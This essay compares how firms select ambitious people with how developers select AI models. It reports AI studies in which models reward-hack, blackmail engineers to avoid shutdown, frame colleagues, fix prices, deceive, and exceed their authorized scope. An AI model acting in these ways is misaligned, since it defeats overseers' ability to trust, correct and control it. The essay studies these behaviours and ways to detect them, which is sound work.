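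*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) tested whether people lose their overconfidence as results come in. It studied about 230 managers who each ran a shop in a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter the company ranked the managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's assessment, and paid them bonuses according to their rank. The median bonus was about 22% of a quarter's base salary, so the managers had good reason to follow their results, and the company told them how they had done.

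The researchers asked the managers to predict their next ranking and compared the answers with predictions based on their past rankings. By this standard, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% were underconfident. On average they placed themselves about half a quintile too high (a quintile is a fifth of the managers). Managers with long experience were about as overconfident as the rest.

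Memory seems to be part of the reason. The researchers also asked the managers to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, which they had learned from the company about two months before. Those who had finished at the very top remembered it accurately, but the others made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers who remembered ranking higher than they had were especially likely to overrate their prospects.

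Yet the overconfident managers performed no worse than the others. A company that promoted on these rankings would not have filtered them out, though the study does not show that it would have favoured them either. They did tend to hire fewer assistant managers, and in an experiment they gave employees less freedom to decide. Overconfidence may have had little effect on their results because a shop manager has far fewer chances to gamble than a chief executive who can buy another company.

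### Luck among top performers

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, show that at the extremes, better results can stop being a sign of greater ability. A board that appoints the manager with the highest payoff may therefore not get the most able one. The paper considers cases where success leads to more success, as when people buy a product because others have bought it. Evaluators don't know how strong this effect is in a given market. An enormous success suggests that it was strong, and therefore that early luck may account for much of the result.

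Something similar can happen even if success does not lead to more success. Suppose each person's result is their ability plus luck. For nine people in ten, ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 1. The tenth has the same spread of ability but works in a volatile business, where luck has a standard deviation of 3. An evaluator who knows these proportions but sees only the result should estimate ability as follows.

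| Result | Best estimate of ability (average = 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 |

A result of 6 almost certainly comes from the volatile business, where most of the variation is luck. A result of 3 more often comes from somebody whose results depend equally on luck and ability, so the evaluator should prefer the person with the 3. Likewise, a board that knew some candidates were gambling might do better to appoint someone with very good results than someone with astonishing ones.

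Success can also mislead when firms back their early winners. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, a later paper by Denrell and Liu, describes an experiment in which eight separate groups could download any of 48 songs from a website. When the site displayed popular songs prominently, early popularity strongly affected the final ranking. One song that independent raters had judged medium quality became the most popular in one group because it had done well there early on.

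When employers give the best clients to a few promising recruits, a recruit who gets them and ends up with middling sales has probably wasted an advantage, and may be less able than somebody with lower sales who never had it. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* reports this pattern in action and adventure films. Average ratings rose with ticket sales at first, fell over a middle range and rose again among the biggest hits. Dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas, showed no such dip.

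Rewarding successful forecasts creates a similar problem. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting a huge hit can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who often makes extreme predictions will occasionally be right about an extreme event. A careful forecaster will seldom predict one, because such events are rare. A company that promotes whoever foresaw its greatest success may therefore promote the person with the most failed predictions.

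More rounds of selection don't necessarily help. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and later fall, even if skilled people take no more or less risk than others. These results show that a company can't safely assume its best performer is more able than the runner-up. But they mostly show what can happen under certain assumptions, and they don't establish how often the best performer in a real company is less able.

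### Promoting the best seller

Even when good results reflect real ability, the next job may require different abilities. Benson and colleagues tested the Peter Principle using records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011.

Sales had a large effect on promotion. The usual chance of being promoted in a given month was only 0.23%. A worker who doubled their sales relative to colleagues, roughly enough to move from the middle of the ranking to the top third, was 32% more likely to be promoted. Having the highest sales on the team added another 0.66 percentage points to the monthly chance.

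The researchers measured managers' quality by how people's sales changed when they moved from one manager to another. If a manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, that manager's subordinates each sold about 6.1% less. The correlation between a manager's earlier sales and later quality was small, about −0.13, and the evidence for it was fairly weak. The evidence was somewhat stronger for managers who took over a team they had not belonged to, whose subordinates sold about 7% less.

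This comparison could be misleading, because a firm that promotes a poor seller has probably noticed some other strength. The poor sellers it passed over might have been terrible managers. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, people promoted only because their firm was promoting many others that month. The better sellers in this group also made the worse managers. The researchers estimate that promoting purely for managerial potential would have raised the average quality of managers by 30%.

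The firms were not necessarily wrong to promote people for their sales, since the prospect of promotion may have made everyone else sell more. They seem to have considered the risk of promoting poor managers, because firms whose managers supervised large teams gave less weight to sales. Sharing sales with many colleagues was a better sign of a good manager, but firms did not consistently reward it. One reason, Benson and colleagues suggest, is that if sharing led to promotion, workers could add colleagues who had done nothing to earn the sale.

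The finding is about skill rather than character, but an AI developer could make the same mistake by choosing a model to manage other agents based on how many jobs it completes alone.

### Targets and cheating

A worker who adds a colleague's name to a sale to win promotion is responding to a reward, which is shaping rather than selection. Companies shape and select workers at the same time, so it takes an experiment to separate the two effects.

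Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma reported an experiment in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004). They asked students to make words out of sets of letters. Some students had a specific goal, some had the same goal and earned money for reaching it, and others were told only to do their best. The students checked their own work and reported their own scores, so they could claim words they had not made.

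Students who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their scores than students told to do their best, even when reaching the goal earned them no money. Cheating was most common among those who fell just short. The researchers assigned the goals instead of letting students choose them, so the goals themselves increased the cheating, though some students may well have been more honest than others.

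A target also makes the last few points worth more than the rest. A student one word short can turn failure into success with a small lie, much smaller than the one a student six words short would need. The same is true of a salesperson one account short of a quota, or an AI coding agent that fails one of the tests its program has to pass.

The American bank Wells Fargo had this problem on a large scale. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined it $100 million after finding that employees had secretly opened accounts in customers' names to meet sales targets and earn bonuses. Some had moved customers' money into the new accounts without permission. The bank itself had identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized.

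In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations by the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had pressed employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, and that thousands of them had responded by providing millions of accounts and products under false pretences or without customers' consent.

Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 people over five years for this sort of conduct, or roughly 1% of the relevant staff each year by its management's estimate. That figure includes only the people the bank caught and dismissed, and it kept having to dismiss more, so it is weak evidence that a few dishonest people were to blame. The most likely explanation is that the targets and the fear of missing them determined how many people gave in, and that character affected who gave in first.

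Selection can then make the problem worse. Suppose 5% of a bank's sales staff cheat, cheating raises their sales figures by one standard deviation, and nobody catches them. Cheats will make up about 18% of the top tenth of sellers, from whom the bank chooses its managers. If the bank caught and removed half of the cheats before ranking its staff, their share would be just under 10%. A manager who got the job by cheating may also be slow to question a subordinate whose figures look too good.

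### Gamblers and rule-breakers among AI systems

These effects don't require anyone to be cruel, vain or hungry for power, so they should carry over to AI systems more easily than a link between narcissism and leadership would. An AI agent doesn't need any opinion of itself to take a risky shortcut, and a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut can still reward it.

Developers can run repeated tests more easily than employers can. These tests work well against gambling that does harm on average, but they make undetected rule-breaking more successful.

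Suppose a developer tests ten AI agents and releases the one with the best score. Nine are equally good, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The tenth is either a gambler or a rule-breaker. The gambler's scores are half a unit worse on average, but have a standard deviation of 1.5. The rule-breaker's scores vary as much as the other nine agents' but are half a unit better on average, because it exploits something nobody checks. The table shows the tenth agent's chance of being released in each case.

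| The tenth agent | One test | Average of 25 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler | 11% | Under 1% |
| Rule-breaker | 20% | 81% |

Averaging 25 tests cuts the effect of luck to a fifth, so the agents' true averages matter much more. The gambler's true average is worse than the others', but the rule-breaker's is better. A gambler whose average was as good as everyone else's would keep its 18% chance, because averaging reduces every agent's spread by the same proportion.

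The rule-breaker is harder to deal with, because its scores make it look like the best agent. The developer has to look at what the agent did to get those scores, such as which files it opened, which passwords it used and whether it altered the tests. Similarly, a bank that wants honest managers has to ask customers whether they wanted the accounts.

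## Does training AI for results produce the same combination of traits?

An agent that scores well by breaking a rule may have learned only that one shortcut, or its training may have made it dishonest in other ways too. Researchers can find out which is more likely by experimenting on models, but not by studying human careers.

Pan and colleagues made an early attempt to study this in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which players can deceive others, do harm and gain power while pursuing their goals. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, but could also steer agents towards better conduct while still playing competently. Later experiments used sales pitches, computer code and simulated businesses instead of games.

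### Wanting power, finishing the job or playing a part

The same bad behaviour can have quite different causes. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study that put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas. Models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

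A model that did this may have had a lasting wish to stay in control. It may instead have been trying to finish its work, which it couldn't do after being switched off. Or it may have been playing a role from fiction, where computers often resist being shut down.

These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. A power-seeking system should take control even when that doesn't help with its current job. A system that is merely persistent should stop seeking control once the job is done, or once somebody offers it a permitted way to finish. If the system is imitating a character, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles a familiar story, and it may do things that serve no purpose.

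Persistence is easy to mistake for a wish for power, because power helps with so many jobs. Tarsney (2025) formalizes this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by considering an agent with random goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent is equally likely to value each one most. One choice keeps the first two outcomes open, and the other leads straight to the third. The agent will prefer the first choice two times out of three, even though it doesn't value open options for their own sake.

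Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that most goals favour power, but concludes that it may predict little. It is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. Extra staff would help with one job, for example, and access to a database with another. The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. Agents in today's experiments have no such chance, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one.

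### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model read a product description and wrote competing pitches for it. Another model played twenty customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning pitch. The election task used candidates' biographies in the same way, and the social media task used news articles.

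In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. This version won over slightly more of the audience on average. GPT-4o checked for several kinds of misconduct in the models' messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the second version of the training.

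| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

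Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but most of the increases were small. The paper's most dramatic figure, 188.6% more disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of social media posts. That is an increase from about 17 posts to 49, which is hard to explain by chance. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

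The models don't seem to have won over their audiences by being dishonest. After the simpler version of the training, Qwen misrepresented products more often (1.4% of pitches, up from 0.9%), yet simulated customers preferred its new pitches to its old ones only 50.1% of the time. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Training on winning messages may have taught the models to write like advertisers, who exaggerate even when it doesn't help.

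Some of the flagged messages fit this reading. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. One post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was at least 78. Both models only wrote messages, so neither had a chance to seek power. The experiment is better evidence that an audience can reward what sounds good at the expense of what is true. Real people responded much as the simulated ones did, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

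### How permission changes what cheating teaches

Embellishing a sales pitch is a small fault and close to the task that the training rewarded. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that misconduct spread much further in models that learned reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in the study that learned to cheat on coding problems went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

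Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately faulty tests that correct programs would fail, and hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually cheated almost every time.

The researchers then looked for misconduct unrelated to coding. An automated auditor put the model through 101 invented situations and scored it on eight kinds of bad behaviour. In another test, the model worked as a trading assistant and learned that its firm would expand the AI trading program if one more human manager broke the rules. The model could trigger the expansion by framing a colleague, which is close to how a person might seek power. In a final test, it could use blackmail to stop the firm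 from installing a system that would monitor it.

Misconduct on these tests rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure, where higher is worse.

Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with a sentence added to the instructions: "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but its scores for other misconduct were close to those of models that had never cheated. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Redwood Research also discusses it as a remedy. In the Anthropic study, it prevented cheating from spreading to other misconduct more reliably than the other remedies tested. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so it may not always work.

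When it does work, the result is evidence against the simple account that rewarding success makes a model ruthless. Both sets of models earned reward for the same kind of cheating, but only those that cheated without permission became more willing to frame a colleague. Whether cheating leads to other misconduct seems to depend on what the cheating meant in context, much as an employee who breaks a rule on the boss's orders may learn something different from one who breaks it in secret.

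However, the permission had to be in the model's instructions while it was being trained to cheat. Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. Next, they trained it to cheat without giving permission in its instructions. Its scores for other misconduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than those of every model that had cheated without being trained on the documents.

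The model was already more likely to interfere with monitoring before it learned to cheat, so some of that misconduct came from the documents. The gap remained when the researchers left out the monitoring test. A personality questionnaire would have missed the problem, because the model gave all the reassuring answers about its beliefs and the training still changed it for the worse.

### Running a business for profit

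Agents also misbehave when nobody has trained them to cheat and they are told only to make money. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Typically, four agents each ran a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each started with $500, set its own prices, bought stock and could email its competitors. Each was instructed to run its business profitably, with no mention of honesty or price-fixing.

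In 20 such years the agents exchanged 2,583 emails. A language model classified each email, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together, these checks flagged 12.6% of the emails for false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. With two other models as judges, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%. All 20 runs included flagged emails.

About 65% of the flagged emails contained false claims of fact, and many of these look like carelessness. The agents could have checked all 137 of their false claims about payments against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read those records within the previous simulated day. The researchers also looked for signs of intent in the available summaries of the agents' reasoning. They confirmed a bad intention in 33 of 218 flagged emails and in none of the 131 flagged for a false claim.

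Price-fixing looks more deliberate. About a fifth of the flagged emails, or fewer than 3% of all emails, proposed or hinted at coordinating prices, and most of the confirmed cases of bad intent were in this group. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to agree on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The classifiers also missed 69 emails that looked innocent but in which the agent's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. The summaries leave out part of the reasoning, so the number of deliberate cases could be higher.

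Fixing prices gives an agent control over the market, but it also raises profit, which was the assigned task. So these emails show a readiness to break rules for the sake of results better than they show a wish for power. Other patterns suggest that circumstances mattered too:

- An agent was more likely to send a flagged email if one of the last five from the same competitor had been flagged. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would turn a rate of 12% into about 18%.
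- Agents that were low on stock also sent more of them (1.58 times the odds), although this link was weaker with the other judges.
- Falling revenue made no detectable difference, though the margin of error was too wide to rule one out.
- The odds fell by about a tenth every 30 days, so the agents behaved worst early in the year.

Selecting the most profitable model would not obviously have selected a dishonest one. A model's profit when it ran a business alone did not predict how often it sent flagged emails in competition. With only 13 models this is weak evidence, but it resembles the finding by O'Boyle and colleagues that job performance is a poor guide to whether a person is narcissistic. The rate of flagged emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and it varied more between models from the same company than between company averages. The details of each model's training probably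 matter a good deal.

The most useful addition to the study would be runs of the same businesses with agents whose instructions also required honesty, or with agents that had no profit goal. Without those runs, it's impossible to tell how much of the 12.6% came from pursuing profit and how much from models that keep poor records whatever their goal.

### Whole characters

None of this explains why learning to cheat at coding should make a model readier to frame a colleague. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation. The three are researchers at Anthropic, and they don't claim to have invented the idea. It goes like this:

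1. By learning to predict text, a language model becomes able to produce many different characters. One Claude model, before any further training, completed an office story in which David secretly wants the same vice-president's job as Linda and gives her a lukewarm reference.
2. Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. The assistant is one of the many characters the model can already produce, and training refines that character.
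3. Each rewarded answer is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. The model becomes more like the sort of character who would have given that answer.

On this account, a programmer who cheats on tests without permission is probably dishonest in other ways, at least in the text that the model learned from, so rewarding the cheating also teaches the model those other traits. This doesn't happen when the model has permission to cheat, because cheating on request suggests obedience. Marks and colleagues compare this to how praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act, while praising real bullying teaches the child to bully.

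This is a kind of correlated selection, but the traits only have to occur together in the model's training text, not among real candidates. *A Case for Model Persona Research* likewise describes personas as bundles of traits that occur together in the training text, and adds that some may be unique to AI systems.

#### Evidence for the hypothesis

Several odd results make sense if models learn whole characters. Training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm people. Training another to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as the country did in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues point out that the only link between the old names and the old number of states is the sort of person who would use both.

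Researchers have also found a pattern inside GPT-4o that controls much of the misconduct that spreads from narrow training. Adjusting the pattern increased or reduced the misconduct. The same pattern becomes active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from text.

An AI can also pick up a motive by imitation. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by naming paperclips. A machine whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded such a goal.

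A study of dark triad traits tests more directly whether unpleasant qualities occur together. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained copies of each of seven models to answer a personality questionnaire as an extremely narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic person would. The training sets were tiny, from 36 items for Machiavellianism to 64 for psychopathy. The trained models then took a different questionnaire, which scores each trait from 1 to 5.

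| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Training a model on narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism raised its scores for all three. Even the models trained on narcissism or psychopathy scored highest for Machiavellianism. In invented dilemmas, training on all three traits together doubled how often models approved of harm that no common moral theory would justify, from 22% to 44% of cases. It also raised the average number of self-serving lies they told from 1.0 to 1.4, out of a possible three.

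These models learned the dark traits directly, though. Nobody rewarded them for initiative, persistence or results, so the study can't show that training a model to be driven also gives it dark triad traits. A model could also have learned just to give whichever answer sounds nastier, without acquiring a personality.

#### Evidence against a single package

The traits can change separately. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) strengthened internal features linked to the dark triad in Llama-3.3-70B, without the questionnaire training. The model became more exploitative but not more deceptive, and the paper concludes that separate circuits produce different kinds of antisocial behaviour. If that holds for other models, a developer might increase one unwanted trait without increasing the others, or remove one and leave the rest.

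Later training can also undo much of what a model picks up from text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI that models learned from before they were trained as assistants, then measured their dark triad traits. The assistant training removed most of the text's effect on personality. Telling the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered all three traits further. Psychopathy stayed somewhat higher in some models, but the results were inconclusive.

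Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. Models make mistakes that few people would make, such as treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is trying to portray a competent assistant and failing, like an author who gets a fact wrong. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its supporters can attribute any behaviour that doesn't fit the character to a failed portrayal.

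Training for results poses a more serious difficulty. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level purely from winning and losing, without reading anything about people. Such a program pursues a goal but has no human character to draw on. If developers rely more and more on rewarding results, their systems could acquire aims in the same way, and knowledge of ambitious people would be a poor guide to them. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier training of this kind could make this possible. They also say they did not notice their hypothesis becoming less useful in 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

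The hypothesis doesn't predict that rewarding drive will produce a ruthless character either, because many sorts of people work for days on a hard problem without giving up, including obsessive scientists, devoted nurses and executives who will do anything to win. Which of them a model comes to resemble should depend on what else the reward favours. The ruthless executive fits best if the reward favours finishing by any means, though the scientist might fit best if the developer penalises overstepping.

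### A model trained for long tasks

Evidence from real use offers the closest parallel to ambitious staff, because developers train models to keep working without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks kept trying where earlier models had stopped at the limits set for them.

Persistence fits best among the possible explanations. OpenAI describes a model that exceeded its authorized scope while pursuing goals people had given it, and does not suggest that the model wanted control for its own sake. The same persistence made the model useful, since it had also disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. But the report gives no figures for how often the model overstepped. It also compares models that may have differed in skill as well as persistence, so an earlier model might have stopped because it ran out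 of ideas.

OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model and trained it further. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a job went on, and training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring before restoring limited access. Over the next several weeks, it saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards. The improvement is encouraging, but better monitoring may account for some of it, and several weeks of limited use is a short trial.

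Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the assigned goal overrode the model's instructions, and doubts that forgetting was the real problem. He also thinks the new training and monitoring do little to remove the model's reason for overstepping. If he is right, the model knew its limits and treated them as obstacles, the way an ambitious manager might treat a spending cap.

Developers could test this by asking the model to state its limits just before it reaches them. A model that had forgotten its limits would get them wrong, while one that puts the goal first would state them correctly and then exceed them. Developers could also train one copy of a model for long tasks, leave another unchanged, and offer both some extra access. If the trained copy took the access only when the job was hard to finish without it, that would suggest persistence. If it also took access that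 was useless for the job, the case for power-seeking would be much stronger. To see how much of the behaviour was imitation, developers could change the setting so that it no longer resembled a story about a rebellious machine.

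## How organizations screen ambitious candidates, and whether AI can be screened that way

A developer can decline to release a model that oversteps its limits without knowing why it does so, just as an employer can turn down a candidate without knowing their motives. Both need good tests to make these decisions well.

In *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders*, De Vries (2018) says employers most need to catch dishonesty, disagreeableness and carelessness. He expects leaders with these traits to do the most damage when they are also outgoing and unemotional. Yet those last two qualities may well impress an interviewer.

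De Vries divides a leader's career in an organization into six stages at which the organization can strengthen or weaken the traits. For each stage, the table gives an example of what an employer could do and the nearest step in AI development.

| Stage | What an employer could do | Nearest step for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Advertise the duties of a post more than its power | None, since models don't apply |
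| Selection | Interview and test applicants | Test a trained version before anyone uses it |
| Socialization | Show newcomers what colleagues won't tolerate | Training, most of which comes before selection |
| Production | Ask colleagues how a manager behaves | Read the logs of a limited trial |
| Promotion | Check conduct as well as results before granting more power | Decide whether to release a model or widen its access |
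| Attrition | Remove bad leaders before good staff leave | Withdraw the model |

### Interviews and integrity tests

Psychologists measure the validity of a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their job performance. Existing employees often have a narrower range of scores than applicants, which makes the correlation look smaller, so researchers adjust it upward. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that earlier reviews had adjusted it too much. Those reviews took the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom firms had seldom hired on the basis of the test being studied, so their scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores.

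*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the new estimates with figures from 1998 and shows that the new ones are lower. The last column gives a low value that about nine in ten workplaces should exceed.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
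| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. It has the highest average validity of any method that Sackett and colleagues reviewed, but it still misses most bad appointments. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a firm that rejects the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants will turn away about a third of those who would have been among the worst 5% of performers. With an integrity test, it would turn away about a quarter of them. Combining methods helps. The average validity across all combinations of five common methods, used alone or together, is 0.47.

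These figures are for overall job performance, which is a poor guide to character, so a method could predict performance well and still fail to screen out narcissists. Dark traits do correlate with the conduct that employers fear. Sui, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Triad traits and workplace bullying*, found a correlation of 0.53 between psychopathy and bullying, though it comes from only five studies, whose results varied widely.

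Candidates can rehearse to beat an interview, and they can beat an integrity test by working out which answers the employer wants. Asking people whether they would ever steal from work reveals little about those who lie easily. Even honest people may not describe themselves as others would. De Vries reports that in work settings, people's ratings of their own personality correlate with others' ratings of them at no more than about 0.30.

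A developer can ask a model the same questions thousands of times in different wordings, which removes most of the luck from the interview. The answers may still mislead, like the reassuring ones that Jose and Stastny's model gave about reward hacking. It would be more useful to ask an agent what it did on its last job and compare the answer with the log. Interviewers also ask human candidates about past conduct, but they can seldom check the answers.

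Developers can also give a model a real opportunity to misbehave instead of an integrity test. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorized scope when given a very hard or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT‑5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without the released product's safeguards, and the newer GPT‑6 Astra never did. An employer would struggle to run such a test on every applicant, and applicants would soon warn one another about it.

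### Asking the people a candidate has managed

References are supposed to show how a candidate behaved when no interviewer was watching, but candidates usually choose who gives them. A manager who flatters superiors and bullies subordinates will choose superiors. Sackett and colleagues' list has no estimate for references.

The US Army tried to remove this weakness when it changed how it chose battalion commanders. Each leads about 500 soldiers, and the Army draws most of its future generals from among them. *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process* (Spain, 2020) describes the old system, in which senior officers scored the files of about 1,900 eligible officers a year, spending about 90 seconds on each. The files contained superiors' evaluations, a list of past postings and a photograph. In a survey of 22,000 soldiers in 2009–2010, 20% said they were serving under a toxic leader.

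In 2019 the Army tested a new assessment on officers from its reserve list, who had narrowly missed selection. Eight of the 26 it approached failed or declined to be assessed. *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army* (McConville and McGee, 2019) reports that the officer ranked last of 30 on the old list came first in the assessment. Those who passed moved up or down by eight places on average. McConville and McGee, the generals promoting the programme, call these figures anecdotal.

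In early 2020, 750 lieutenant colonels with good files went through the full four-day version. They took fitness, writing and reasoning tests, tackled an obstacle course in teams and talked to a psychologist. On the last day each had a structured interview with a panel of generals and colonels, who sat behind a black curtain so that looks and uniform badges could not sway them. Candidates had to wait 30 seconds before answering, so that extraverts, who think aloud easily, would not have an advantage. Panellists asked what candidates had done in real situations rather than what they would do in imaginary ones. The organizers rotated the questions in case they leaked.

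The panel also saw ratings from peers and subordinates. Officers could previously choose which peers and subordinates commented, according to Army Times' *How the Army picks battalion commanders could get a major overhaul* (2019). For this panel, a computer picked raters at random from people who had worked with the officer in the past five years. The U.S. Army collected 17,283 anonymous ratings, about 23 per candidate. Raters reported how often the officer behaved in particular ways, including abusive ones, and did not have to judge the officer's personality.

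The Army chose 436 commanders, 150 of whom would not have been chosen under the old system. Another 25 officers had files good enough for a command, but their panels judged them not ready, many because of strong and consistent evidence of toxic behaviour.

So the programme rejected fewer than 6% of the officers whom the old system would have appointed. If the number of posts was the same under both systems, the other 125 or so lost a command because somebody else scored higher. Superiors' evaluations still carried the most weight in the final ranking. The check on conduct that the programme added to the record of results changed relatively few decisions, though each rejection may have spared several hundred soldiers a bad commander.

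The figures don't show whether the new commanders led better than the officers they displaced. Spain, an Army colonel who advised the programme and moderated one of its panels, wrote that the Army would know in a few years which commanders had succeeded. Even then, a fair comparison would be difficult, because the rejected officers never got a battalion.

Officers also found ways round the assessment. General Charles Hamilton lost his post as head of Army Materiel Command after an investigation found that he had tried to get round the process to win a command for a subordinate. Task & Purpose reports that 54% of eligible officers opted out of the assessment in one year, up from an average of about 40%. Most of those surveyed in 2024 gave personal and family reasons. Opting out could keep some bad leaders out of command, but it would keep out good ones too.

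The Army ended the programme in 2025 and went back to relying on superiors' reviews. Officials did not explain the decision in detail, according to Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*. A screening method can therefore be dropped for reasons unrelated to how well it works, and the same could happen to a developer's safety tests when a rival is about to release a better model.

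For AI, the nearest equivalent of asking a candidate's subordinates is asking people who deal with a model but whom it has little to gain by pleasing. The users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update were poor judges of it because it flattered them. A developer could pick finished jobs at random and ask other people affected by them, such as the owner of a database that an agent used on someone else's behalf. The developer could also question the AI agents that worked under the candidate model, but if they are copies of the same model, they may share its faults and fail to detect them.

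### Trial periods and wider powers

A trial period lets an employer watch someone do the job. The closest method with a measured validity is the work sample, in which a candidate does a piece of the job as a test. Its average validity is 0.33, and it varies less between workplaces than the validity of interviews or integrity tests does. An employer can test sales staff by having them sell something, but a work sample for running a company is much harder to devise.

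A manipulative candidate can pass a trial by behaving well until it ends, like the schemer in Cotra's story. Other candidates have nothing to hide yet. *Leader selection, development, or diagnosis* gives the example of Ken Lay, the chief executive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He apparently showed no obviously destructive traits for most of his corporate career. Some psychologists think that power brings out abusive behavior in people who are prone to it. If so, no trial in a junior post would reveal it.

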